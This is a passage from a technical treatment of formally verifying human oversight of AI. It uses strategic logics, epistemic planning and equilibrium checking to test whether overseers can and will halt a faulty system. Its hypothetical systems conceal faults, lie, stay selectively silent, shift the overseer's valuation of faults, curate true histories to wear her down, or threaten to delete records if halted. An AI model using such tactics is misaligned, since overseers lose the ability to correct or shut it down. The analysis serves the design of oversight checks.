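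### Two overseers who remember what they saw

A real overseer remembers at least some of what she has seen. If we allow strategies that depend on everything an agent has observed so far, the general problem becomes undecidable, meaning that no program gives the right answer for every model and formula. Alur and colleagues announced this in their original paper, based on an unpublished result by Mihalis Yannakakis. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) gave a formal proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*.

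The proof uses Turing machines, which are idealised computers with an endless tape of cells, a head that reads and rewrites one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules. A rule sets the new symbol, the new state and whether the head moves left or right, based on the machine's internal state and the symbol under the head. The machine halts when no rule applies or the head would run off the left end of the tape. No program can determine, for every machine, whether it will halt.

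Dima and Ţiplea turn any such machine into a game structure with three agents, and ask whether agents 1 and 2 together have a strategy for

⟨⟨{1,2}⟩⟩G ok.

The proposition "ok" is true in every state except one error state. Agent 3 sees everything and is outside the coalition. Agent 1 sees only light 1 and agent 2 sees only light 2, and each light shows one bit per round.

Each run of the game represents one position on the tape, either a cell or a separator between two cells. Together, the runs of a given length represent the whole tape at one moment. Agent 3 determines a run's position by choosing when the run leaves a starting track, on which lights 1 and 2 flash alternately.

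| The run represents | Flashes of light 1 | Flashes of light 2 |
|---|---|---|
| the left border | 0 | 0 |
| cell 1 | 1 | 0 |
| separator 1 | 1 | 1 |
| cell 2 | 2 | 1 |
| separator 2 | 2 | 2 |

Agent 1 can't tell cell 1 from separator 1, because light 1 flashes once in the same round in both. Agent 2 can't tell separator 1 from cell 2. This pattern continues along the tape, so agent 1 can't tell each position from one of its neighbours, and agent 2 can't tell it from the other.

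Suppose the head is on cell 1 and the rule is to write a new symbol, change state and move right. In the run for cell 1, agent 1 can avoid the error state only by playing this rule. The cell then takes the new symbol. Because its strategy is uniform, agent 1 must also play the rule in separator 1, which records it. In the next round, agent 2 must play the recorded rule in separator 1 to avoid the error, and so must also play it in cell 2. Cell 2 then receives the head and the machine's new state. These two rounds of the game carry out one step of the machine. For a move to the left, the two agents swap roles.

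If the machine never halts, agents 1 and 2 can each work out what it would do at every step and play accordingly, so they have a strategy that avoids the error forever. If the machine halts, some run reaches a point where every available action leads to the error. The formula is therefore true exactly when the machine never halts, so a program that could always evaluate it would solve the halting problem. According to Dima and Ţiplea, the construction works for de re strategies too.

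In terms of oversight, agents 1 and 2 are overseers with different monitors, and agent 3 is a fully informed AI system. The control formula concerns reaching a halt rather than avoiding an error, but Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2017), in *Decidability results for ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall*, cite an older proof that the problem is also undecidable when a team has to reach a goal. These results rule out a method that works for every model, though particular models may still be easy to check.

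### Why a single overseer escapes

The simulation depends on two agents who each see something the other doesn't. With agent 1 alone, cell 1 would still be linked to separator 1, but nothing would link separator 1 to cell 2, so the head could never reach that cell.

For a single overseer, a program can track the set of states she can't rule out. She always knows this set, so the program can treat each set as one state of a larger game with perfect information, at least if she can see when the system has halted. If the concealing system never reset its switches, a failed press of the left one would shrink the set from two possibilities to one, and pressing the right one would then halt the system. The actual system's resets bring back both possibilities each time, so the program finds no strategy that guarantees a halt.

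This method always gives an answer, whatever the AI system can see, but it can be slow. A model with 20 states has more than a million non-empty sets of states.

### Restrictions that make teams checkable

Berthon and colleagues prove that the problem is decidable under hierarchical observation, where we can rank the agents so that each can tell apart any two states that a lower-ranked agent can. Their method requires this only of the coalition's members, since everyone else may do anything. For example, a coalition would qualify if it consisted of an operator, a shift leader who sees the operator's screen and more, and a safety director who sees everything the shift leader sees.

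Managers and their staff don't always form such a hierarchy, even when each manager sees everything their staff see. If two operators under one manager each see something the other doesn't, neither can be ranked above the other, so the theorem doesn't cover a coalition that includes both. The manager's broader view doesn't change this, because the two operators can still be in the position of agents 1 and 2.

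The ranking may change during a run, as long as it accounts for what people remember. For example, the night shift can replace the day shift at the top if the day shift passes on everything it has learned. Berthon and colleagues also consider runs that temporarily have no ranking. Checking these remains decidable if everyone can tell whether the goal has been reached and the formula doesn't nest one coalition's abilities inside another's. The control formula meets the second condition because its outer operator belongs to the empty coalition. To meet the first, every overseer would have to be able to see whether the system has halted.

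Even with hierarchical observation, the problem is nonelementary, meaning that its running time grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height, such as 2ⁿ or 2 to the power 2ⁿ.

A simpler arrangement is to give every member of the coalition the same information. If they watch the same screen, or immediately tell one another everything they see, they can act as one overseer. This doesn't fit a team in which managers know more than their staff, unless the managers share everything they know. Like distributed know-how, it also depends on a secure channel between members.

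Another option is to limit memory. Vester models an agent with k memory states, which reads its current observation, updates its memory and acts. One memory state is the memoryless case. Two are enough for "press left, then right", which no memoryless strategy can do. For a given bound on the number of memory states, which counts towards the size of the input, the problem is Δ₂ᴾ-complete, as in the memoryless case. If memory must be finite but can be any size, the problem is undecidable. In Vester's proof, two players must recite the configuration a Turing machine has reached, after a number of rounds that they don't know in advance. They can do this with finite memory only if the machine eventually repeats itself, and whether it does is also undecidable.

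Limiting the overseers' memory works for any team, whatever each member can see, including two operators with different screens. It is also realistic, since no person remembers everything. If the program finds a strategy with three memory states, the overseers also have one under perfect recall. But if it finds none, a strategy with four states might still exist.

When a computer can't determine exactly whether the overseers have a strategy, a specifier can still settle some cases with simpler checks. A polynomial-time check can show that the overseers have no strategy even with perfect information, which means they have none with less. Finding a strategy that needs only a small memory shows that they do have one. The question stays open only when they have a strategy with perfect information but none with a small memory.

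| Restriction | What it assumes about the overseers | Does it fit when managers see all that their staff see? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical observation | each can be ranked by what they see | yes, if staff with different screens can also be ranked | nonelementary |
| Shared information | all see or are told the same things | only if managers pass everything down | exponential, for a goal such as a halt |
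| Bounded memory | each has at most k memory states | yes | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Bracketing | none | yes, but some cases stay open | that of the two simpler checks |

### Checking beliefs and searching for misleading messages

The belief accuracy invariant has no strategic operator except the one for the empty coalition. For a fixed system with finitely many states, including the overseer's possible beliefs, checking it is ordinary temporal-epistemic model checking. The program visits every reachable state and compares the overseer's beliefs with the facts in that state. Rushby's search for mismatches between a pilot and an autopilot was a check of this kind. If the overseer's beliefs depend on what she remembers, the program must also track the set of states she considers possible, which takes longer but still finishes. The number of overseers with different screens doesn't matter in the way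 it did before, because the program doesn't have to find a strategy for them.

A specifier might also want to know whether *any* sequence of messages could mislead the overseer. This is a question of epistemic planning, which studies how to bring about states of knowledge and belief. *Reachability Games in Dynamic Epistemic Logic (2019)* defines the plan existence problem as deciding whether some sequence of available actions achieves a goal, given a model of what agents know or believe. Here the actions are messages, and the goal is a state in which the system is faulty but the overseer believes it is sound.

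This problem is undecidable in general. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017) reports that this holds even with only two agents and actions that change only what agents know or believe. With finitely many basic facts, one agent can be informed or misinformed about them in only finitely many essentially different ways. But two agents can also have beliefs about each other's beliefs, beliefs about those, and so on. Each message can make the model larger, so a search may never run out of new situations. A game structure that represents lies by including such belief models in its states may therefore have infinitely many states.

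Whether the problem is decidable depends largely on the actions' preconditions, which must be true for the actions to take place. The problem is decidable if every precondition concerns only basic facts, such as "the system is faulty". *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (2026) shows that it is undecidable if preconditions may also mention what an agent knows or believes about such facts, even if they can't mention beliefs about beliefs. Van Ditmarsch's lies have this kind of precondition, because a speaker who lies that φ must believe ¬φ. But the theorem covers a broad class of actions, so it doesn't establish that a search through lies alone is undecidable.

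There are several ways to make the search manageable.

- We can model the beliefs of the overseer alone and treat the system as an outside speaker. *Dynamic Term-Modal Logics for First-Order Epistemic Planning* (2019) lists planning with a single agent among the decidable cases. In the running example, where the only fact is whether the system is faulty, the program would have just a handful of situations to search. But this overseer can't wonder whether the system believes its own report.
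- We can restrict the messages. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning*, the problem is PSPACE-complete (solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, though possibly not in polynomial time) if preconditions concern only basic facts and actions don't change those facts. It falls to NP-complete for certain kinds of message, such as public and private announcements.
- We can limit the number of messages. With ten possible messages and sequences of up to eight, there are about 111 million sequences to try. The result doesn't rule out a deception that takes nine.

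*A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)* (2023) makes the problem decidable in another way, by adding an axiom about how agents' knowledge of each other's knowledge interacts. This is of little use here because its logic represents only knowledge, which is always true, so it cannot represent an overseer who believes a lie.

### What current tools can handle

The tools that can check the largest models assume perfect information. *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a checker for ATL\*, the richer version of ATL. The checker represents sets of states by compact diagrams instead of listing them. It took under an hour and a half on a test model of counters with more than three million states, whereas a version that listed the states took over 27 hours on one with about half a million states. These times are for runs of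 limited length, and checks on endless runs were often slower by several orders of magnitude.

Their cybersecurity example is closer to oversight. Two automated defenders with a shared budget protect five servers from an attacker. Each learns about a server only by monitoring it, so they form a coalition whose members see different things. To avoid the undecidable problem, Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli kept perfect information in the model and wrote rules that limit a defender's actions according to the suspicious signs it has observed. The tool handled more than a million states in under an hour. But the smallest budget that guaranteed a successful defence ranged from 10 to 14, depending on which of four sets of rules they used. An overseer's guaranteed ability to halt a system could similarly depend on how the modeller approximates what the overseer knows.

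Tools that look for strategies simple enough for a person to use handle much smaller models. If the length of a strategy's conditions is capped at a fixed limit k, checking takes polynomial time in the size of the model, but the number of candidate strategies grows very quickly with k. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026), Aruta, Malvone and colleagues report that an existing tool took about five minutes on a model with 12 states and ran out of time at 14. They had a language model propose strategies and a conventional checker, VITAMIN, accept or reject them. This method handled a model with 50 states and a coalition of 11 agents in about 200 seconds.

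An accepted strategy is valid even if the language model is unreliable, because the checker verifies the strategy. The method gave the right outcome in 92% of 1,411 test cases. It was counted as missing a strategy in 72 cases, so its failure to find one is weak evidence that the overseers can't halt a system.

Checking a formula is also useless if it doesn't express what the specifier meant. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, trained language models to turn English requirements into ATL and ATL\* formulas. Their best model got the meaning right 84% of the time. Some of the 1,100 sentences in their dataset are ambiguous. "The overseers can halt the system" would also be ambiguous, because it may mean that each overseer can do so alone or only that they can do so together.

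### From a model to a learned system

Three million states is still a tiny number compared with the number of messages a language model can write. With 100-word messages and a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possibilities. That is too many to give each one its own transition, so a modeller has to group them into a few kinds, such as the running example's reports of "sound", reports of faults and silence. The result of a check applies to the real system only if the simplified model covers everything the system can do.

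For conditions on ability, the modeller can make cautious assumptions. The control formula requires a strategy that works whatever the system does, so giving the system more moves can only make the formula harder to satisfy. If the formula is true when the system can do anything that seems physically possible, it remains true for a system that can do less. A cautious model of the overseers leaves out any moves, observations or memory that they might not have.

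This approach doesn't work for the belief invariant. A modelled system that may report anything can report "sound" when it is faulty, so an overseer who believes its reports will have a false belief on some run. The honest system therefore fails the check along with the lying one. To tell them apart, the model has to include how the system chooses its reports. Rushby could write down an autopilot's behaviour as a small state machine, but a learned system has no such description. Its developers can test what it reports in a sample of situations, but a model built from those tests may be wrong about others.

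## Conditions on changes in what overseers want

The belief accuracy invariant doesn't exclude a system that reports every fault honestly but persuades the overseer not to mind faults. To exclude such a system, a specification needs a condition on the overseer's preferences, and whoever writes it has to decide which preference changes to allow.

### How a suggestion changes a ranking

*Dynamic logic of preference upgrade* (van Benthem and Liu, 2007) treats a suggestion as an operation on a model, just as dynamic epistemic logic treats a message. Its models add a preference relation to the usual relation for knowledge. We write s ≤ t when the agent finds world t at least as good as world s. If both s ≤ t and t ≤ s hold, she is indifferent between them. If neither holds, she can't compare them.

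In one example, someone is indifferent between taking a trip and staying home until a friend says "Let's take a trip!" If she accepts the suggestion, she drops the link that made staying home at least as good as the trip, so she now prefers the trip. In general, suggesting φ removes every link s ≤ t where φ is true at s and false at t.

Three worlds are enough for the overseer, and she ranks them

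*fault runs* < *halted* < *sound round runs*.

Suppose the system suggests that she let it continue. It continues in the first and last of these worlds, so the suggestion removes only the link from *fault runs* to *halted*. She still likes a sound round best, but she no longer thinks halting is better than letting a fault run. She doesn't think halting is worse either, because a suggestion adds no links.

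A command does add them, from every world where φ is false to every world where it is true. If a command to let the system continue follows the suggestion, her ranking becomes

*halted* < *fault runs* < *sound round runs*.

Without the earlier suggestion, the command would only have made her indifferent between *fault runs* and *halted*, since she would have kept the old link alongside the new one. A stronger operation, which Souza, Vieira and colleagues (2019) call a radical upgrade in *A Dynamic Preference Logic for reasoning about Agent Programming*, removes the old link and adds the new one in one step. It puts all the worlds where φ is true above all the others and keeps the old order within each group. They give each agent one order for how plausible worlds are and another for how desirable they are, so an upgrade can change what an agent wants without changing what she believes. In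 van Benthem and Liu's logic, too, a suggestion leaves the agent's knowledge unchanged.

In this logic, a colleague can't undo the damage by suggesting the opposite. If a safety officer responds to the system's suggestion with "Let's halt it", the overseer also drops the link from *halted* to *sound round runs*. Halting is then incomparable with both alternatives, so she has no view on it. Van Benthem and Liu remark that people often settle conflicting suggestions by the authority of whoever made them, but they leave this out of their logic.

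The ranking is also too coarse for the running example. Moving the value of a faulty round from −100 to −30 leaves the three worlds in the same order but makes an uninformed overseer continue instead of halting. Van Benthem and Liu acknowledge that many settings need the intensity of preferences as well as their order, and refer to an extended version of their paper in which an upgrade adds or subtracts points. The preference-shifting system adds 70 points to *fault runs*.

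### Changing how she compares uncertain options

A system can change how an overseer compares sets of possible outcomes, as well as how she ranks single worlds. She has to compare sets when she doesn't know whether there is a fault, because halting leads to *halted* but continuing may lead to either of the other two worlds. In *Dynamic Preference Logic of Preference Lifting*, Chang (2026) studies lifting schemes, the rules by which people extend a ranking of single worlds to sets of worlds. One scheme compares the worst world in each set, and another compares the best.

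Chang's example is an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman about a disease that affects 600 people. Participants choose between a programme that is certain to save 200 people and one that has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. They tend to choose the gamble when the description counts deaths and the certain programme when it counts survivors. On Chang's reading, they rank the possible results the same way under both descriptions, but the wording about deaths leads them to compare the programmes' best outcomes, and the wording about survivors leads them to compare the worst.

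In Bonnet and colleagues' terms, an overseer who compares worst outcomes is a pessimist and so halts the system, while one who compares best outcomes is an optimist and so lets it continue. The system could therefore keep itself running by describing each halt as the certain loss of a good round, if that wording led the overseer to compare best outcomes.

Chang proves that no change in the ranking of worlds can have the same effect as a change of scheme, as long as every scheme respects the ranking when each option has only one possible outcome. Suppose a new ranking under the old scheme gave all the same comparisons as the old ranking under a new scheme. The two combinations would then agree on options with a single outcome, where each scheme reproduces its ranking. So the two rankings would be the same, and therefore so would the two schemes.

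The overseer behaves differently depending on whether a system changes her ranking of outcomes or her scheme for comparing uncertain options. If she still compares worst outcomes, the system can make her continue only by getting her to rank *fault runs* at least as high as *halted*, and she would then let known faults run too. If the system changes only her scheme, she still halts whenever she knows of a fault. A condition that protects only her ranking would not cover a change to her scheme, so the specification should also fix how she compares uncertain options, for instance by their expected value, as in the running example.

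### Preferences inside a concurrent game structure

Li, Lorini and Mittelmann (2025), in *Rational Capability in Concurrent Games*, add preferences to the models that ATL uses. At each state, each agent has a ranking of all the infinite runs that start there. Preferences are stable if, whenever state v can follow state w, the agent satisfies

λ ≤ λ′ at v exactly when wλ ≤ wλ′ at w,

where λ and λ′ are runs from v, and wλ is the same run with w placed in front. The agent judges two futures on arrival as it judged them one step earlier.

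Rankings of long runs contain information about how strongly the overseer prefers one outcome to another, which the ranking of three worlds lacked. Suppose she ranks runs by their total value and compares halting now with running six more rounds, one of them faulty, and then halting. By her original valuation, the six rounds are worth 5 × 10 − 100 = −50, so she prefers to halt now. Once the system has changed the value she assigns to a fault from −100 to −30, the six rounds are worth +20 and she prefers to run them. The shift changes her ranking of runs, so it violates stability.

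The condition can also be violated when nobody has influenced anyone. The overseer judges each decision by its own round, so today she is indifferent between futures that differ only in tomorrow's round. Tomorrow she will care a great deal about that round, which counts as a change of preferences. Li and colleagues call preferences short-sighted if the agent is indifferent between runs that share the same next state. They note that an agent whose preferences are both short-sighted and stable must be completely indifferent from the second state on. This is a problem because their efficient checking procedure covers only short-sighted preferences, and they expect checking the general case to take exponential time. A simpler requirement for the running example is that the overseer's table of values (10, −100 and 0) stay the same at every decision.

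Li and colleagues also use preferences to strengthen the claim about ability. One of an agent's strategies dominates another if it leads to a strictly better run whatever the other agents do. In their logic, R-ATL, the formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ʳᵃᵗ Xφ means that the members of A have strategies that guarantee φ at the next state, and that none of these strategies is dominated. In their example, two vehicles meet at an intersection, and each prefers crossing to waiting but ranks a collision worst. A vehicle can rationally ensure that there is no collision at the next step, but not that it eventually crosses.

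If preferences are unstable, rational ability can disappear in a single step. In a model from the paper's appendix, an agent moves from one state to a second, where it can stay or go back. Before moving, it prefers to stay in the second state forever, so it has a rational strategy for staying. Once it arrives, it prefers to go back, and every strategy that stays is now dominated. Similarly, an overseer may intend on Monday to halt any faulty system, but no longer want to on Tuesday after a long conversation with one. A specification should therefore evaluate her rational ability again at each decision.

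R-ATL assumes perfect information, so to test the condition on an overseer who can't see faults, we can let chance determine whether the system is faulty at the same moment she decides.

| Overseer's move | System sound | System faulty, original value | Faulty, after a shift to −30 | Faulty, after a shift to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| continue | 10 | −100 | −30 | +1 |
| halt | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Continuing dominates halting only if it is better in both conditions. At −30, halting is still better when the system is faulty, so it is not dominated and she keeps her rational ability to halt the system. At +1, continuing is better in both conditions, so she can no longer rationally halt the system.

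If the overseer can see the system's condition, halting a sound system is dominated by any of these valuations. Requiring rational ability at every decision would therefore reject even the honest system. The requirement has to be

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G((decision ∧ faulty) → ⟨⟨h⟩⟩ʳᵃᵗ X halted).

All five test systems satisfy this condition. The preference-shifting system moves the overseer's value only to −30, and the costly-halt system makes halting worth −20, which is still better than −100. In both cases her decision depends on the one-in-five chance of a fault, but dominance ignores probabilities. The condition detects a system that has made her indifferent to harm or made her prefer it, but detecting a moderate shift requires predicting her actual choice, as equilibrium concepts do.

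### Forbidding changes

Stability forbids every change in what the overseer wants. It is easy to test, because her valuation can be recorded when she is appointed and compared with later ones, without working out what caused any difference. It also protects the judgement for which her employers chose her.

But suppose a fault causes a serious accident, and the overseer revises her valuation of a faulty round from −100 to −200. She has become more careful, yet the change counts as a failure under the specification. Since the condition covers all runs, even the honest system fails it in any model where an overseer can change her mind for reasons unrelated to the system.

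A narrower rule forbids only the changes that the system causes. To make this precise, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions, by letting the person's reward function change over time, partly in response to what the AI system does. They assume that the system has the option of doing nothing, and use "natural evolution" to mean how the person's reward function would change if the system took that option. A system influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the possible courses of her reward function.

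This rule lets the overseer learn from accidents, colleagues and books, and holds the system responsible only for its own effects. But the system would break the rule even by giving her an accurate account of the accident, if that led her to revise her valuation to −200. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues consider, doing nothing is the only behaviour that remains optimal under such a constraint. The system's designers would also have to know how she would have changed without it, which they can't observe and could only estimate from comparable overseers who don't work with the system.

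Read literally, the rule also has a loophole, because it constrains only how her preferences are distributed over time. Suppose that in a random fifth of rounds, she is in a mood where faults don't bother her. The system reports faults honestly, so she lets a fifth of them through. Suppose also that faults occur at random in a fifth of rounds. If the system could bring on her mood in exactly those rounds, the mood would be as frequent and as random as before, but she would let every fault through. The rule should therefore cover her preferences together with the state of the system.

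### Choosing the valuation that counts

A specification can instead let preferences change but define which ones to judge the system by. The average values for one decision in the running example are as follows.

| What runs | Faulty round worth −100 | Faulty round worth −30 | Faulty round worth +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (no system) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sound rounds only (honest) | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| sound rounds and 40% of faulty ones (selectively silent) | 0 | 5.6 | 8.08 |
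| every round (preference-shifting) | −12 | 2 | 8.2 |

The preference-shifting system scores −12 under the overseer's initial valuation, no matter how content she has become. Persuading her does not in itself raise that score, and a valuation recorded in advance is hard to tamper with.

However, an initial valuation can be wrong, and judging by it can lock the error in. Carroll and colleagues imagine Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob would hate this now, but if he saw them he would become a conspiracy theorist and want more. A system that serves his initial preferences avoids this, unless he was already a conspiracy theorist at the start. Then the best policy by those preferences is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he ever stops believing. Asking him again from time to time may not help, since he will repeat what he has come to believe.

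Using a person's initial preferences as the standard also does not always remove the reason to change that person. In another of their examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his initial preferences pushes him into that life and keeps him in it even though he is unhappy.

Judging a system by its overseer's later preferences can favour a system that shifted them, although hindsight usually improves judgement. An overseer who has watched a system for a year knows more about living with its faults than she did on her first day. But once her valuation has shifted to −30, she values the preference-shifting system at +2, which is better than having no system. If her valuation shifts above 0, running every round beats the honest system, at 8.2 against 8. Carroll and colleagues describe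 judging by final preferences as giving a system free rein to influence people. Judging each moment by the preferences held at that moment is little better. The first conspiracy theory loses 100 by Bob's original standard and each later one gains 100 by his new standard, so converting him produces a net gain from the third theory onwards.

One could also judge each round by what the overseer would have valued by then if the system had done nothing. This avoids relying on either values fixed at the start or values the system has manipulated. It still has the problem of estimating what would have happened, and if a person's views would have deteriorated anyway, the system would serve those deteriorated views.

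Carroll and colleagues offer a way to avoid choosing among the valuations a person could come to hold. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every one of them. This condition allows a policy to influence people, as a tutor or a therapy chatbot is meant to. In the table, the honest system passes and the preference-shifting system fails because of the −12.

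The selectively silent system also passes, with a 0 in its worst column. Carroll and colleagues further require that no other policy be at least as good by every valuation and better by at least one. This excludes the silent system if the overseer could only come to hold the valuations −100 and −30, since the honest system is better by both. But if someone could persuade her to adopt +1, the silent system would be better by that valuation and would pass again. Adding a possible valuation can also make the conditions exclude too much. If a campaigner could convince her that even sound rounds are worth −5, the honest system would be worth −4 by that valuation, and only having no system would pass. Carroll and colleagues likewise find that only inaction passes in Bob's case.

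### Allowing change by approved means

Most people would judge a change of mind by how it came about. Evidence and open argument are acceptable ways to change an overseer's preferences, but flattering her or wearing her down is not. In a concurrent game structure, the specifier could mark certain transitions, such as a training course or a review meeting, as approved and require that her preferences stay the same across all others.

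The mathematics can't determine which means of influence are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues show that Bob's story can be retold, with the same states, actions and rewards, so that the same influence seems desirable. Someone has to decide which means are legitimate, and if the overseer decides, a system can start by influencing her view of legitimacy.

A system can also use approved means to manipulate an overseer. Suppose it is allowed to show her true case histories. It has thousands, and each week it picks ones in which a fault turned out to be harmless. Every history is accurate, and if the system also reports the overall figures, her beliefs about the average fault may be accurate too. But after a year of these stories, she may mind faults much less. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover who selects the material as well as what kind of material it is.

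Putting the overseers' preferences in writing helps. In *Deontic Logic and Changing Preferences*, van Benthem and Liu describe a version of their logic in which a ranking follows from an explicit, ordered list of criteria. An organisation could keep such a list for its overseers and allow changes to it only at meetings in which the system has no part. In *Logical dynamics of some speech acts that affect obligations and preferences*, Yamada (2008) distinguishes commanding someone from changing what they prefer. An employer can likewise oblige an overseer to halt every system that the written criteria count against, even if her own attitude to faults has changed. She may disobey, but others could then see that her decisions differ from the list.

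### Overseers who learn

The objection to all these restrictions is that good overseers learn. A person whose valuation can't change won't respond to new evidence about harm, and if an organisation treated every change of mind as a sign of manipulation, its overseers would soon keep their doubts to themselves.

Much of this learning changes beliefs and only looks like a change in preferences. Suppose the overseer values a faulty round at −100 because she expects it to damage 50 customer records and values each damaged record at −2. An audit then finds that a typical fault damages only 15. Her valuation should now be −30, although she cares about each record as much as before. If the system instead persuades her that a damaged record matters only −0.6, her valuation also becomes −30, but her estimate of 50 records hasn't changed. The specification can allow the audit and forbid the persuasion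 by holding the value per record fixed and leaving the number of records to the belief accuracy invariant, which the system would violate if it lied about the number. Carroll and colleagues can't make this distinction in their model, because they combine beliefs, emotions and preferences in a single "cognitive state".

The separation works only as far as people can state what they ultimately care about. An overseer may come to see that a harm she never counted, such as customers' distress, matters a great deal. No fact about the records has changed, and from the outside her new concern looks like any other shift in values. She might have reached it by reflection, or the system might have led her to it because the concern makes halting seem crueller than letting a fault run. Colleagues who have had no contact with the system can still judge whether her reasons are convincing. This check is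 slow, and the colleagues who have the final say can also be wrong, but it allows people's preferences to change.

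## Checking what overseers would choose instead of what they could choose

An overseer who now values a faulty round at −30 instead of −100 can still halt the system, and halting is not a dominated choice for her. To check whether she will halt it, we have to predict her choice from what she wants and what she expects the system to do. Rational verification uses game theory to make this prediction, and checks a property only on the runs that can occur when every agent pursues its own goals well.

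### Equilibrium runs

Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Concurrent Games*, set out the problem for concurrent game structures. Each agent has a goal, written as a temporal formula that a run either satisfies or doesn't. A strategy profile contains one strategy for each agent, and it produces exactly one run. A profile is a Nash equilibrium if no agent whose goal fails could achieve it by changing only its own strategy. There are then two decision problems:

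- E-Nash: does the property hold on the run of at least one Nash equilibrium?
- A-Nash: does it hold on the runs of all of them?

For oversight, the property is G((decision ∧ faulty) → X halted), or "if faulty, then halted".

Suppose this property is also the overseer's own goal, and she has a strategy that guarantees it. Then it holds in every Nash equilibrium, because in any profile where it failed she would do better to switch to that strategy. If a system persuades her to want the system kept running instead, a run full of faults becomes an equilibrium and the answer to A-Nash becomes no. The control formula is true in both cases because she has the same strategies in each.

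Both problems can take doubly exponential time, on the order of 2 to the power 2ⁿ (the class 2EXPTIME). *Verification with Common Knowledge of Rationality for Graph Games* (Nakanishi, Takata and Seki, 2024) reports that a program can search for an equilibrium with a given property within this limit when all goals are temporal formulas. That search answers E-Nash. It also answers A-Nash if the program searches for the opposite property, because A-Nash fails exactly when some equilibrium lacks the original one.

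Any method takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. If two agents have opposite goals, φ and ¬φ, an equilibrium in which φ holds exists exactly when the first agent has a strategy that guarantees φ, since otherwise the second would change its strategy to prevent φ. Deciding whether such a strategy exists is the problem of synthesising a program from a temporal specification, which is already 2EXPTIME-complete.

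### Threats and fixed policies

A Nash equilibrium can rest on a threat that nobody would carry out. Suppose the system can delete the organisation's records as it shuts down, which would make the overseer lose 200 and leave the system slightly worse off too. Its strategy is to delete them if she halts it. She knows of a fault but lets the system run, because she would lose 100 that way and 200 by halting it. The system never has to act on the threat, so it loses nothing by making it, and neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

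A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes this because it requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including histories that would not occur if the strategies were followed. Once the overseer has pressed the switch, deleting the records only harms the system. A system that chooses well at that point leaves them alone, so the overseer halts it.

Which concept suits an AI system depends on whether the system actually makes a new choice at that point. A trained system may delete the records out of a habit learned in training, whether or not the deletion still helps it. It is therefore safer to model the system's policy as fixed. *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games* (Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard, 2023) studies this version of the problem. It fixes the strategy of one player, the Leader, and asks whether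 every rational response by the other players satisfies the specification. If the system's fixed policy is to delete the records, it will carry out the threat, and the design fails under either concept.

How hard this check is to compute depends on the type of payoff. Brice and colleagues show that it is coNP-complete for both kinds of equilibrium when each player cares about its average payoff over an endless run. When each player instead has a resource, such as fuel, that must never run out, the check is undecidable.

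They also point out that if no rational response exists, the Leader's strategy passes automatically, because the definition only requires that every rational response be acceptable. This can happen for subgame-perfect equilibria in games with average payoffs. A system could therefore pass by leaving its overseers without any stable way to respond. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) closes this gap by checking the responses that are as rational as possible, meaning those that minimize the most any player could gain by deviating.

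Games with a fixed number of rounds do not have this problem, even with random events such as the faults in the running example, because working backwards from the last round always produces a subgame-perfect equilibrium. *Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (Rajasekaran and Vardi, 2026) studies how hard it is to check whether a proposed profile is an equilibrium of such a game. It reports the surprising result that subgame-perfect equilibrium is easier to check than Nash equilibrium, even though it is the stricter concept. Checking a subgame-perfect equilibrium takes at most a polynomial amount of memory, whereas checking a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete.

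### Could and would in one formula

*Reasoning about temporal properties of rational play* (Bulling, Jamroga and Dix, 2008) introduces ATL with plausibility, which makes equilibrium analysis, usually a separate question, part of the logic. The modeller describes a set of plausible strategy profiles, such as the Nash equilibria, and an operator Pl restricts the formula after it to plausible play. Within the scope of Pl, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that A has a plausible strategy that makes φ true against all plausible responses by the others.

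A specification can then combine ability with expected behaviour:

⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G(running → ⟨⟨h⟩⟩F halted) ∧ Pl ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G((decision ∧ faulty) → ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩X halted).

The left half is the control formula, which covers everything the system could do. The right half applies the target only to plausible runs. Keeping both is prudent, because a system that behaves well in equilibrium may still have disabled the switch. The modeller decides what counts as plausible, so the logic can express other standards of rationality as easily as Nash equilibrium.

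### The check on the five systems

To check each test system, we fix its policy and look at the overseer's best responses to it. Her strategy must be uniform, meaning that she makes the same choice in situations she can't tell apart. In the models of Gutierrez and colleagues, strategies depend on the full history of states, so an overseer would see every fault, whatever the system reported.

| System | Best response | Does some best response meet the target? | Do all? |
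|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | halt when it reports a fault | yes | yes |
| Concealing | press either switch when it reports a fault | no | no |
| Lying | always halt | yes | yes |
| Selectively silent | halt on a report; after silence, either choice | yes | no |
| Preference-shifting | always continue | no | no |
| Costly-halt | always continue | no | no |

The check catches the preference-shifting and costly-halt systems, which the conditions on ability and know-how both missed. Each system leaves the overseer with payoffs that make continuing better for her than halting, so she lets faults persist.

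The lying system passes the check because an overseer who knows its policy ignores its reports and halts it. But a human who trusts the reports lets it continue, and so lets through every fault that she would stop according to the check.

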